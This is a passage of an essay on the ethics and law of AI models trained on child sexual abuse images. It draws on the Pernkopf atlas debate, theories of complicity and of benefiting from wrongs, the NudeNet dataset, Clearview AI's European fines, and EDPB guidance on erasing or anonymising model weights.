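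Polak adds the condition that anyone who uses the atlas must tell everyone what the drawings really are. Isser Yehuda Untermann, a former chief rabbi of Israel, advised the same openness when he was asked about sacks of earth that contained the remains of murdered Jews. He said to bury them under a massive monument that explained what was there. Polak thinks that being open about the drawings gives the dead at least some of the dignity they are owed.

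The woman with the painful knee was not dying, so her case stretches the exception for saving life. Polak and Michael Grodin, a physician who worked on the protocol with him, have warned against stretching it too far. But it is hard to believe the surgeon should have closed the atlas and ended the operation, and few people on any side of the debate say so.

Those who want doctors to stop using the atlas argue that doctors rarely need it. The Medical University of Vienna, which now owns the surviving original paintings, takes roughly this view. Nerves branch differently in different people, so even a perfect plate may mislead a surgeon with an unusual patient, and surgeons can prepare by practising on donated bodies. In *Nerve surgeons' assessment of the role of Eduard Pernkopf's atlas*, a survey with 182 responses, only 13% of the surgeons used the atlas. Some also worry that continued use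 suggests great science is possible if one ignores ethics.

Others would let doctors use the atlas as long as they are open about its history. Hildebrandt (2006) recommended this in *How the Pernkopf Controversy Facilitated a Historical and Ethical Analysis*, and Belviso and colleagues agree that any use requires explicit acknowledgement. Some defenders also say that healing people with the atlas is a fitting tribute to those who died for it. Hartsock and Beckman object that the people in the plates "do not die for textbooks." They would still keep the book in the classroom, but to teach history and ethics as well as anatomy. *Body of evidence* describes a similar approach at one library, which moved its copies into a historical collection after Vienna wrote to libraries in 1997. Its librarians later used them in a seminar for medical students.

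Someone could also treat the atlas like any other book, since its plates are accurate regardless of whose body was dissected, and the surgeon using it did nothing to that person. Much of the older work in anatomy has a similar past. The bodies in Vesalius's 1543 atlas were those of executed criminals. Even the modern Visible Human Project, which some people proposed as a substitute for Pernkopf, used the body of an executed prisoner. This is a good reason not to treat Pernkopf's atlas as unique, but it could equally be a reason to be more open about whose bodies the other works used.

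A weaker defence is that nobody has proved whose bodies the plates show. Hartsock and Beckman reply that the proof is missing mainly because of a bomb, and that we should assume some of the people were victims. Similarly, an image-model developer that kept no list of the pictures it downloaded can't treat the missing list as evidence in its favour.

Openness seems to me the least that users of the atlas owe, and it may be all that a surgeon owes during an operation. It would do less to justify an image model. Surgeons can avoid the plates from the Nazi years and use the others, but nobody can run a model without the part that came from a survivor's photograph, because that part is spread over all the weights. A surgeon who opens a plate also looks at one person's body, whereas a general model usually shows nothing of any one survivor. And survivors of child abuse can speak for themselves,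 while a rabbi and a group of historians had to think on behalf of the dead people in the atlas.

### Joining a wrong after it is over

It is odd to call Mackinnon complicit in executions carried out long before she became a surgeon. Complicity usually means helping with or joining in a wrong, and a person can't help with something that is finished. Likewise, a developer who downloads a photograph in 2022 can't thereby have helped an abuser take it in 2002.

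Philosophers disagree about what makes someone complicit even in a wrong that is still going on. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, describes the common-sense view that I am accountable for a harm only if I made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. Christopher Kutz rejects this view in *Complicity* (2000). His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which about 8,000 airmen took part. The city would have burned even if any one of them had not taken part, so if accountability required making a difference, none of them would seem to be accountable for the fire. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of the book, Kutz argues that each airman is accountable because he intentionally took part in what they did together.

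Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), put more weight on causes. They think complicity requires a contribution to the wrong, or at least one that might have mattered, and that it comes in degrees. How much blame people deserve depends on how bad the wrong was, how much they contributed, whether they acted freely, whether they knew what they were contributing to, and whether they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A man who drives burglars to a house, knowing their plan, is deeply complicit. The shop assistant who sold them gloves also contributed, but she had no idea what the gloves were for.

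The two accounts can give different answers. Suppose a man joins a gang of robbers and guards a back door that nobody was ever going to use. Kutz can simply say that he took part in the robbery. Lepora and Goodin have to say that his guarding the door might have mattered. Some philosophers think an intention that causes nothing can't make anyone liable, but most people would hold this man partly responsible for the robbery.

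Someone can still become complicit through what they do after the fact. A dealer who buys stolen bicycles every Friday pays for them after the thefts, but he contributes to each theft because the thieves steal expecting him to buy. Pernkopf's institute was closer to this dealer than Mackinnon is. According to Hartsock and Beckman, executions were sometimes delayed because the institute had no room for the bodies. That doesn't show that the state killed anyone to supply the anatomists, but the anatomists were part of the system while it was running.

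Using what was wrongly made can also encourage similar wrongs in future, even if it had no influence on the original one. The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964, tells journals not to publish research that breaks its rules. Rejecting such a study does little for the people the researchers mistreated, but it is meant to show other researchers that they will gain nothing by mistreating people.

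Keeping an image model that was trained on abuse images encourages careless developers, though it hardly encourages the abuse itself, because abusers don't take photographs in the hope that a developer will train on them. If a company can skip the check for abuse images, release its model and keep selling it after someone finds such images in the training data, its competitors have less reason to pay for the check. So people who use such models may be contributing a little to another survivor's picture ending up in a training set.

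### Benefiting from a wrong

A company can benefit from a wrong without having contributed to it. Daniel Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), argues that even people who benefited innocently and involuntarily can owe something to the victims. He thinks that anyone who sincerely condemns an injustice should want to undo its effects, and that it is inconsistent to condemn it while refusing to give up what one gained from it. If you learn that your grandfather's house came from a family the state had driven out, you can't just say how terrible that was and go on living there as if it had nothing to do with you.

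This can't apply to every benefit. A locksmith gets more work after a wave of burglaries, and nobody thinks he owes the victims his profits. Christian Barry and David Wiens suggest in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (2016) that innocent beneficiaries have special duties to the victims only if receiving or keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. If you unknowingly buy a stolen bicycle, the owner has to go without it for as long as you keep it. The locksmith's extra income doesn't prolong the burglary victims' losses.

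Model weights look more like the locksmith's income than the bicycle. Goetze (2024) similarly argues in *AI Art is Theft* that developers who copy a digital picture without permission don't deprive the artist of it, so they can't harm the artist in the way that stealing a painting does. Goetze thinks they steal the artist's labour instead. But a survivor has lost control over who uses a record of her abuse, and a company that deletes its weights doesn't return that control to her. On Barry and Wiens's test, the company sustains a harm to her if the model contains her photograph, if it can produce pictures of her, or if she suffers from knowing that it is in use.

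Butt's account gives a survivor more, because it requires only that the company gained from the wrong. Her picture barely improved the model. The company gained mainly by saving the money it would have spent on screening the data, and it saved that money by neglecting her and everyone else whose pictures a screen would have caught. An accountant could estimate the cost of screening, but not the effect of one picture on the weights. A company that took Butt seriously might start by paying survivors at least the amount it saved.

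### The developer, the company and the user

These theories treat the developer, a company that builds on the model, and an ordinary user very differently.

The developer's main wrong is training on a survivor's photograph without her consent. This wrongs her directly, whoever took the photograph, even if the developer is not the abuser's accomplice, and in most cases it isn't. Whether the developer knew affects how much blame it deserves. Since December 2023, though, anyone who trained a model on the original LAION-5B has had good reason to suspect that the data contained abuse images. A developer that has kept releasing such a model since then can't plead ignorance, and it is still benefiting from having skipped a check it should have made.

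Suppose a small company builds a photo-editing app on an old version of Stable Diffusion, whose training data it didn't choose. On Kutz's account, it is hard to say that the company takes part in the developer's wrong, since it meant only to make an editing app. On Lepora and Goodin's account, it may contribute to the next wrong by rewarding a careless supplier, and a large customer contributes more than a small one. Goetze notes that it isn't clear how many models still in operation were trained on the contaminated versions of LAION-5B, so the company may not know whether its model is one of them. But it can ask its supplier. If the supplier can't or won't say, the company should look for a model with better records, and the case for switching is strong where one would do the job nearly as well, which is how the Vienna anatomists think about the atlas.

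An ordinary user who makes a birthday card has much less to answer for. She can't inspect the training data, has almost no influence on whether anyone screens it, and benefits very little. I doubt that she wrongs anyone, though once she knows the history she has some reason to choose another model. The case is different for a user who makes sexual pictures of a real person, because that person can object to the pictures themselves.

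### One picture in 5.8 million

The hardest objection to all this is that the confirmed abuse images were a very small share of the dataset. Outside bodies confirmed about 1,000 of the images that Thiel reported in LAION-5B, or one in 5.8 million of its 5.85 billion entries.

If a developer trained on the whole dataset in batches of 2,048 pictures, only about one batch in 2,800 would include a confirmed image. Even in that batch, the other 2,047 pictures would each contribute as much to the change in the weights. The confirmed count is a minimum, but even if the real number were 16,000, five times everything that Thiel suspected, these images would make up only about one entry in 360,000. The developer can therefore argue that a model trained without any of them would behave almost the same. Two training runs on identical data, with different random noise, might well differ from each other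 by more.

The confirmed images would be a larger share of the pictures that matter most for sexual outputs. If one entry in thirty were sexual, for example, they would be about one in 190,000 of those. Nobody can lawfully test how much this matters, but for most requests the developer is surely right.

The developer may have wronged a survivor by copying her picture, and she may suffer when she learns of it. But on the common-sense view that Levine describes, if the model would have been practically the same without her picture, neither its existence nor the people who use it harm her.

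A 1975 example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover makes this kind of reasoning look suspicious. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one person's lunch. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers still lose their entire lunches.

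The bean example supports the claims of survivors less well than those of everyone in the training set taken together. The beans add up to a lunch, but all the confirmed abuse images together barely change the model. Without the billions of pictures in the full training set, though, there would be no model, so a developer can't dismiss everyone's claims by pointing out that it could have done without any one picture.

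A survivor can instead argue that a wrong doesn't have to change the outcome. In 2016 the US Supreme Court decided the case of Terrance Williams, a death row prisoner in Pennsylvania. The state's highest court had unanimously ruled against him, and its chief justice was the former prosecutor who had approved seeking the death penalty for him. The state argued in effect that one vote out of six could not have changed the result. The Supreme Court held that Williams was entitled to a new hearing whether or not the vote had been decisive, because he had a right to judges who hadn't already taken a side.

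The survivor's claim is similar. She had a right that nobody use a record of her abuse to make a product, and she doesn't have to prove that the product would have been different without it. If the strength of her claim depended on her share of the training pictures, a company could cut it to a tenth by training on ten times as many, which can't be right.

I find this answer convincing about training, but its implications for the finished model are less clear. A new hearing gave Williams the unbiased court he had been denied. Retraining a model can't undo the use of the survivor's picture, although it would mean that nobody was still relying on that use. It is also far more expensive than a hearing, and users who did nothing to her would bear some of the cost. She may still be entitled to it. But the fact that the use could wrong her without making a difference doesn't show that the model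 must be discarded.

If leaving out the picture would have made no difference to the model, the developer had no good reason to keep it in. Before training, the developer could easily have dropped every picture on a hash list and lost nothing. After training, the same picture is hard to remove. So the objection may help someone deciding whether to keep a model they inherited, but it does not excuse the developer who trained it.

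### NudeNet

Some people train models on sexual pictures to protect others. Researchers use NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images, to train programs that detect nudity, for example so that a website can hide or remove explicit pictures. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced that the dataset contained abuse images.

According to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, its analysts matched the pictures against known material and reviewed them by hand. They found nearly 680 images they knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims, including Canadian and American survivors. The Centre did not search for abuse images it didn't already know about, so there may be more. The pictures came from social media, image hosts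 and adult pornography sites.

The dataset had been on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, since June 2019. The Centre asked the site to remove it, and the images are no longer available there. By then the Centre had found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier or model.

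The misused pictures are still a small part of the data here, but the developer's argument from their small share is much weaker because the dataset doesn't contain billions of pictures. Nearly 680 pictures out of 700,000 is about one in a thousand. If we count only the pictures of known victims, it is about one in 5,800, roughly a thousand times the rate of confirmed images in LAION-5B.

In *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, Maiberg (2025) asked Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA, whether the purpose of detecting nudity excuses training on such images. Farid replied that the victims had almost certainly not consented to this use: "Even if the ends are noble, they don't justify the means in this case."

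The pictures of abused children weren't really a means of protecting children, however, because the researchers didn't choose them for that purpose. They scraped the web for nudity and failed to check what they had. The surgeon in St. Louis could at least say that she needed that particular plate. Nobody needed pictures of abused children to teach a program to recognise naked adults, so the classifier's purpose can't justify including them.

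The purpose matters more to what should happen now. A classifier labels or scores pictures and can't generate them, so survivors have no reason to fear new images from it. Someone who uses it to keep sexual pictures off a children's website is doing some good, and might even stop an abuse image from spreading. Switching such a filter off could leave people worse protected. But 700,000 pictures is a tiny dataset by current standards, and the classifier's users could remove the abuse images, train a new classifier on the rest, and then retire the old one. Cost is a weak excuse for not retraining a nudity detector, though a company could cite it for a large image generator.

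A tool built to find abuse images is a harder case, because its makers may need such images for training. If a hotline trains a detector on pictures it lawfully holds, and the detector helps find children who are still being abused, its case is much closer to the surgeon's. Even then, someone may still have to ask the children in the pictures, many of whom are now adults.

### Asking survivors

Most of the public comment on these datasets has come from charities that work with survivors. When news of the images in LAION-5B broke, Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre called it "another slap in the face to victims" (CKPG Today, *‘Slap in the face’*, 2023). He may well be right, but he was speaking about survivors, who might put it differently or disagree with one another. Jane Doe has made her own view clear by suing xAI, but she is one person. The 150 survivors the Centre surveyed for its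 2017 report described what it is like when people share their images, and could hardly have commented on image generators, which barely existed.

It would be unwise to guess what survivors want. One survivor might want her pictures used in every detector that could protect another child, while another might find that unbearable. Someone could also accept a detector run by the police but refuse an identical one sold by a company.

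The Yad Vashem symposium that published Polak's protocol also made recommendations about newly discovered remains of Nazi victims, and these offer a starting point. Institutions should try to identify each person, notify the family, and follow any known wishes of the victim. If they can't trace a family, they should turn to representatives of the groups to which the victim may have belonged. Hotlines and police forces already know who many of the survivors in abuse images are, and some survivors have asked to be told whenever their images turn up. Developers shouldn't contact survivors, since that would require telling the developers who the survivors are.

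A hotline could ask survivors who have agreed to be contacted what uses they would accept, and record their answers next to the fingerprints on its hash list so nobody would have to ask again each time. If a survivor didn't answer, the hotline would treat that as a refusal. Being asked may itself upset people, as the notice about AI-generated images upset Doe, so the question should come through a lawyer or a support worker if the survivor prefers that.

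A survivor's consent would have to be for something specific, such as one detector run by one organisation for a fixed time. Open-ended consent isn't enough, for the reasons Benn gives, and a survivor who agreed to help the police at 25 may feel differently at 40. Many pictures show more than one child, and one survivor can't consent on behalf of another. If nobody knows who the child is, a panel of survivors could advise, but its members couldn't consent for her.

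A survivor also cannot consent now to what a developer did years ago. She can forgive it or agree to the model's continued use, but a company would have to accept that she might do neither. Hartsock and Beckman warn that it would be absurd to treat the crimes behind the atlas as a failure to get a signature. The same is true of the crimes behind abuse photographs, because no consent form could make those images ordinary data.

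Some researchers will worry that refusals would leave them with too few pictures. That could happen with a detector of abuse images, and the researchers should then tell survivors so and let them weigh it. The developer of a general image model doesn't have this problem, because it has already argued that losing any one picture would make no real difference to the model.

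## Clearview AI and the European rules on erasing a model

European data protection law lets a survivor, on her own initiative, require a company to erase the personal data it holds about her. If the company had no right to the data, she needn't show that it harmed her. This works well enough for a stored photograph, but it is much less clear whether it works for a model trained on that photograph.

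### The right to erasure

The right to erasure is in Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. It has applied throughout the EU since 2018, and Britain kept a very similar version when it left the EU. Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable living person, whom the law calls the data subject. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller. Processing means doing almost anything with the data, including storing it.

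A controller must erase a person's data "without undue delay" if any of six grounds applies. The grounds include that the person has withdrawn the consent the controller relied on, and that the controller processed the data unlawfully. A survivor would rely on unlawful processing, since she never consented. There are exceptions, for example where the controller needs the data for a legal claim or where erasing it would seriously impair scientific research. A research group might try the research exception for family photographs, but it is hard to imagine a court accepting it for an abuse image.

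Because storing data counts as processing it, a company that keeps data without a legal basis breaks the law for as long as it keeps it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held in 2023 that people must show they suffered some damage to get compensation. They don't need to show damage to have the data erased.

A controller that has published the data must also take reasonable steps, given the cost and available technology, to tell other controllers that the person wants them to erase their copies. This could be the most demanding part of Article 17 for a developer that has put its weights online for anyone to download, if the weights contain the person's data at all.

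Most survivors whose photographs were in LAION-5B don't know that a company has their pictures, so a right to make a request is little use to them. National data protection authorities can act on their behalf. Article 58 lets these authorities ban processing and order erasure, and in March 2024 the CJEU ruled that they can order erasure even if nobody has requested it. The case concerned a Budapest district that had collected residents' data to pay out pandemic aid. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the court read Article 17 as imposing two independent duties, one to erase data when the data subject asks and the other to erase unlawfully processed data even without a request.

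### Clearview's thirty billion photographs

Clearview AI, a New York company, has collected more than 30 billion photographs from social media, news sites, police mugshots and other public sources, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). Its customers, mainly police forces, upload a picture of someone they want to identify. Clearview gives them other pictures of the same face and information that helps identify the person.

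To find those pictures, Clearview uses a neural network that turns each face into a list of numbers, called a vector or template. Developers train such networks so that two pictures of the same person give similar vectors and pictures of different people don't. If u and v are the vectors of two faces, a typical system calculates

s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and lower otherwise, and the system treats a score above some threshold as a match.

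Clearview has photographs, vectors and a network. Each vector comes from one face in one photograph, so the company could delete one person's vectors much as it would delete rows from a spreadsheet. The network's weights are more like those of an image generator, since no weight corresponds to any one person.

In one of the first European cases, Matthias Marx, a German who had found out that Clearview held pictures of him, complained to the data protection authority in Hamburg. In January 2021 the authority told the company to delete the vectors, the numbers that represented his face. The campaign group noyb, which supported his complaint, objected that the order left his photographs in place. The opposite happened with LAION-5B, where LAION removed links to photographs but the model weights learned from them stayed in use.

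Five other authorities then fined the company:

| Authority | Decision | Fine | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in Italy and erase it |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting data on UK residents and erase it |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in Greece and erase it |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million more in April 2023 | Stop processing data on people in France without a legal basis and erase it |
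| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | End the continuing violations, with further penalties for failing to do so |

The Austrian authority ordered less. In May 2023 it found that Clearview had broken the law and told the company to erase the data of the one person who had complained, according to *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of the national authorities.

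The GDPR leaves little room for a business like Clearview's, judging by the Dutch authority's reasoning as the Library of Congress reports it. A company that can't claim consent usually claims a "legitimate interest" in the data, and that interest has to outweigh the interests of the people the data is about. The authority held that Clearview's commercial interests didn't qualify. Vectors made to identify people are also biometric data, which has special protection. The authority thought it particularly serious that Clearview obstructed people who tried to find out what it held about them, and noted that some of those affected were children.

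There is little sign that these orders made Clearview delete much. The company had two months to comply with the French order but sent no proof that it had, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). The French authority had threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, so the €5.2 million it later imposed corresponds to 52 days. Two years after the Italian decision, the Dutch authority found that Clearview had knowingly continued to process data unlawfully after other countries had punished it.

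Even a willing company would struggle to carry out an order to erase the data of everyone in France. A photograph seldom shows where a person lives, so Clearview would have to investigate the people whose privacy the order protects or delete far more than the order covers. According to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, Clearview has argued in the British case that a deletion order could end its business. That may well be true, but a business that consists of using people's data unlawfully has little claim to survive the data's removal.

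### Why the fines have had so little effect

The fines in the table total €95.7 million plus the British £7.5 million, or a little over €100 million. PPC Land reports that Clearview has systematically ignored them and continued to operate.

Clearview can do this because it has little in Europe for the authorities to seize. When France fined the company, its then chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that it had no clients or premises there and that EU privacy law didn't apply to it, according to Fortune (2024). American courts have long refused to collect fines for foreign governments. Clearview didn't object to the Dutch decision, so it lost the right to appeal, as JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024) explains. Its chief legal officer called the decision unlawful and unenforceable, and so far it has not been enforced.

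In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, where some breaches of the GDPR are crimes. The managers could be held personally liable and possibly imprisoned, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). A complaint is only a request for prosecutors to act, but a conviction might matter more than another fine because it could stop the managers from travelling to Europe.

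Clearview did appeal the British fine. The GDPR covers a company outside Europe if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people inside Europe, or to offering them goods or services. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, the lowest level of the British tribunal system, held that Clearview's work was connected with monitoring and so came within the law's territorial reach. But because the company's customers were foreign police and security agencies, the tribunal thought its work fell outside the law's subject matter. It therefore held that the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law in Britain, had no power to issue the fine or the order (11KBW, *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*).

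The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO*, the First-tier Tribunal has to consider whether Clearview broke the law. But Clearview first got permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026. No judgment had been reported by early December.

*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three grounds of the appeal, based on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the Commissioner. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour itself, and that its processing "relates to" monitoring by its customers. Its third ground is that, even if it loses on the second, its work for foreign states is exempt. Privacy International replies that only the states themselves could claim such an exemption, not a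 private company working for them. This seems right to me, because a client's immunity doesn't make a contractor's own acts lawful.

The case is about jurisdiction, and after more than four years no British tribunal has ruled on whether Clearview may keep the faces. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use these rules against an image model, because Clearview ought to be an easy case. It has the photographs and a separate entry for each face, and its whole purpose is to identify the people pictured.

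Regulators can enforce the rules much more easily against developers with offices and customers in Europe. A company that sells image generation to people in the EU is subject to the law wherever it is based, and it has sales there to lose. For these developers, the difficult question is whether the model contains anybody's data.

### The Hamburg authority and Mia Müller

In July 2024 the Hamburg authority, which had told Clearview to delete the numbers representing Marx's face, published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, which argues that language models don't store personal data. If so, keeping one on a server isn't processing, and nobody can demand that the owner erase anything from it. People can still make demands about what they type into a chatbot and what comes out. Training on personal data can also still be unlawful, but that doesn't make it unlawful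 to use the finished model.

The authority's argument starts from how language models handle text. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than words, and replaces each with a number. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns that, at least in some contexts, "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does ("Mühe" is German for effort). This is a fact about German and contains no information about any particular Mia Müller.

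The authority compares this with what the CJEU has treated as personal data, including IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each points to a particular person or something belonging to that person. A library card number, for example, is personal data for someone who can look it up in the library's records. A single token doesn't point to anyone, and the authority thinks the learned relationships between tokens don't either.

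This is consistent with the order about Marx's face. A Clearview vector is made to identify one person, while a weight in a language model results from adjustments for millions of texts by different people. The Danish authority had made a similar point in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report. Such a report can give the average height of ten thousand men without revealing any one man's height.

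But an average of one man's height is information about him, and a model may come close to that for anything it has memorised. The Hamburg authority replies that some of what looks like memorised data may be coincidence, since a model can produce a plausible sentence about Mia Müller without having read it. It also relies on a CJEU rule that information is personal data only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Extracting training data takes expertise, time and millions of queries, and might be a crime under German law. Checking the result takes access to the training set, which is generally secret. The authority mentions researchers who spent only about $200 on an attack, but notes that this covered the queries and not their expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

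This may be true of an outsider searching blindly for anyone's data, but it is less convincing for a picture, or for someone looking for her own data. Stable Diffusion produced Ann Graham Lotz's portrait when researchers typed in her name, and anyone who knows the portrait can recognise it without the training set. The developer may also still have the training set. The Hamburg paper covers only language models, and its argument about tokens doesn't fully apply to image models, though its point about abstraction does.

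Other German authorities were more cautious. Baden-Württemberg's authority said in October 2024 that numbers which encode data can identify a person, and that providers must assess whether third parties could extract personal data from a model, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The German federal commissioner's 2025 consultation on personal data in models started from the idea that models can memorise it.

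### When a model is anonymous

The EDPB decided the general question against Hamburg in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued in December 2024. The Irish authority had requested the opinion on 4 September 2024, the day it ended a court case against X over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. National authorities must take "utmost account" of the opinion, but it offers general considerations and doesn't decide whether any particular model is lawful.

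The Board says that some models can never count as anonymous because their makers designed them to provide data about people in the training set. Its example is a generative model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to imitate that voice. The same reasoning applies to a model fine-tuned on photographs of one woman to produce pictures of her. Anyone who makes or shares a model of a named victim is therefore processing her personal data. She can ask the controller to erase the whole file, because the file's additions to the weights contain only what the model learned from her.

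For other models, the Board starts from the idea that training data can remain "absorbed" in the weights even though they look nothing like it. Information can relate to someone when it is encoded in a form that only a machine can read. A model counts as anonymous only if, using all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, two likelihoods are insignificant for any data subject:

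1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
2. that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Whether a method is "reasonably likely" depends on how unusual the record is, how much time and money the method takes, what technology exists, and who has access to the model. The Board expects authorities to demand more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use. This puts models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a disadvantage, since nobody knows who has a copy or what they might try.

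The European Data Protection Board's test for whether a model is anonymous is strict because it must be met "for any data subject". Researchers extracted 109 training pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and about 63 of them (58%) had a recognisable person as their main subject. That version would therefore be very unlikely to count as anonymous, even though it has kept almost nothing about nearly everyone else in its training set.

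The test is also broader than the copyright question in the Munich and London cases, which was about copies of particular works. A picture of someone's face is information relating to that person even if it isn't a copy of any photograph, and the Board accepts that data inferred from a model can be personal even if it is inaccurate. When Stable Diffusion produced a recognisable Barack Obama, the researchers didn't count this as extraction, but under the GDPR it would probably count as obtaining personal data about him from a query. So if a model had learned a child's face from eight photographs, her claim would not depend on whether it could reproduce any of them.

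The developer has to prove that the model is anonymous. The Board suggests looking at whether the developer avoided collecting personal data, filtered it before training, used methods that limit how much any one record affects the weights, and tested the model against known attacks. Passing a test is evidence only about the attacks the developer tried. If the developer's records are too poor to confirm the claim, the authority can find that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. Developers who kept no list of the pictures they downloaded would have trouble meeting that duty.

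The Board's list of attacks includes membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given picture was in the training set. Hamburg had set these tests aside because they show what a developer trained on, not what the model stores. But for a survivor, the fact that her picture was in a set of abuse images is itself sensitive. If someone could reliably learn this from the weights, the model would reveal something about her without producing any picture.

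### After unlawful training

The Board also considered what happens to a model if its developer processed personal data unlawfully to train it.

Suppose first that the model still contains some of the data and the developer itself runs it. If an authority orders the developer to delete that data, the developer can't keep processing it in the model. Without such an order, the Board doesn't treat the model as automatically unlawful. If the developer claims a legitimate interest in running the model, the unlawful training counts against that claim, because it affects the risks to the people in the data and what they could have expected. An authority has to decide case by case how much it counts.

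A company that runs somebody else's model has to ask how that model was made. It should check where the data came from and whether a court or an authority has found the training unlawful. The riskier its use of the model, the more thoroughly it should check. This gives legal force to the advice that the company with the photo-editing app should question its supplier. A company that ignored the Stanford report on LAION-5B while building on an early version of Stable Diffusion could hardly say it had made an appropriate assessment, even though the report was not a decision by a court or an authority.

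If the developer trained unlawfully but the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, so the unlawful training doesn't affect its later operation. The Board adds that a claim of anonymity isn't enough and that an authority must check it. Hamburg had reached much the same result for every language model, so they disagree over how many models count as anonymous.

Someone whose photograph left no recoverable trace in an anonymous model can complain about the training, but under this law she has no complaint about the company that runs the model now. This is close to the trace argument, in which the wrong ends when training ends and the weights are its product.

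An authority that finds an infringement can fine the developer, restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The Board says that authorities can use these measures against the original training even if the finished model is anonymous. Read literally, this means that an authority could order a developer to erase a model that contains no personal data because of how the developer trained it. The Board doesn't spell this out, and a developer would contest it.

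### Whether erasing the model is proportionate

Any such order must be proportionate. The Board suggests that authorities weigh the seriousness of the infringement, the volume of data, the risks to the people the data is about, and whether the order is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider alternatives, such as having the developer retrain the model.

For abuse images in a general model, gravity and volume support opposite conclusions. Few misuses of a photograph are more serious, but LAION matched only 2,236 entries out of 5.85 billion. An authority that gave much weight to volume would be treating survivors' claims as weaker because there were few survivors. It would do better to judge the abuse images by their gravity and use volume to decide how much to worry about the hundreds of millions of ordinary photographs.

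Retraining a model is sometimes feasible. Stability AI's then chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said in 2022 that the computing for the first Stable Diffusion would have cost about $600,000 at market prices. For a company that raised over a hundred million dollars that year, this is a modest price for correcting a grave wrong. Retraining one of today's largest models would cost vastly more. An authority could also consider that the developer could have checked the pictures against a hash list beforehand for very little money, though the Board doesn't list this as a factor.

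Erasing the developer's copy of the model wouldn't remove the others. The developer would have to report the erasure to the companies it had given the data to, unless this was impossible or took disproportionate effort, and each company would have to justify keeping its own copy. The GDPR doesn't apply to people who use a copy at home for purely personal purposes, so the right to erasure can't be used against them, though criminal law would still apply to some uses.

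The Board gives no example of an authority that has ordered a developer to erase its weights. The Clearview orders concern data about people and don't cover the network that makes the vectors. X ended the Irish case by agreeing permanently not to use the disputed posts to train Grok, and the Irish authority's announcement didn't mention deleting any model. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, but that case was about future training. The Munich order that Suno stop storing six songs in its model is closer to an order to erase weights, though it comes from copyright law.

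### French guidance, the EU court and the proposed changes

The French authority gave more practical advice in 2025. Developers should test whether people can extract personal data from a model and document the result. If the model isn't anonymous and someone asks for erasure, the authority prefers retraining. If retraining would be disproportionate, the developer may instead filter the data out of the model's outputs. Cost and practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing the request.

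For a survivor, a filter is a poor substitute for erasure. It may stop strangers from seeing her picture through the company's website, which matters a great deal, but the company would still keep the picture, and a filter can't protect her from people who have their own copy of the weights.

In September 2025 the CJEU ruled on when coded data is personal. After a Spanish bank failed in 2017, the EU body responsible for winding up banks had collected comments from shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and passed the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The court held that the comments would be personal data for anyone who could reasonably find out who had written them, but not necessarily for everyone else. So the EU body, which had the key to the codes, might be processing personal data while Deloitte was not.

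For weights, this could mean that a model is personal data for the developer who still has the training set but not for a small company that bought access to the model. But a face, unlike a code, can identify someone without a separate key. Someone who extracts a recognisable face from a model may know the person, or may work for a police force that can use Clearview to find the name. The ruling therefore helps the holder of a text model more than the holder of an image model.

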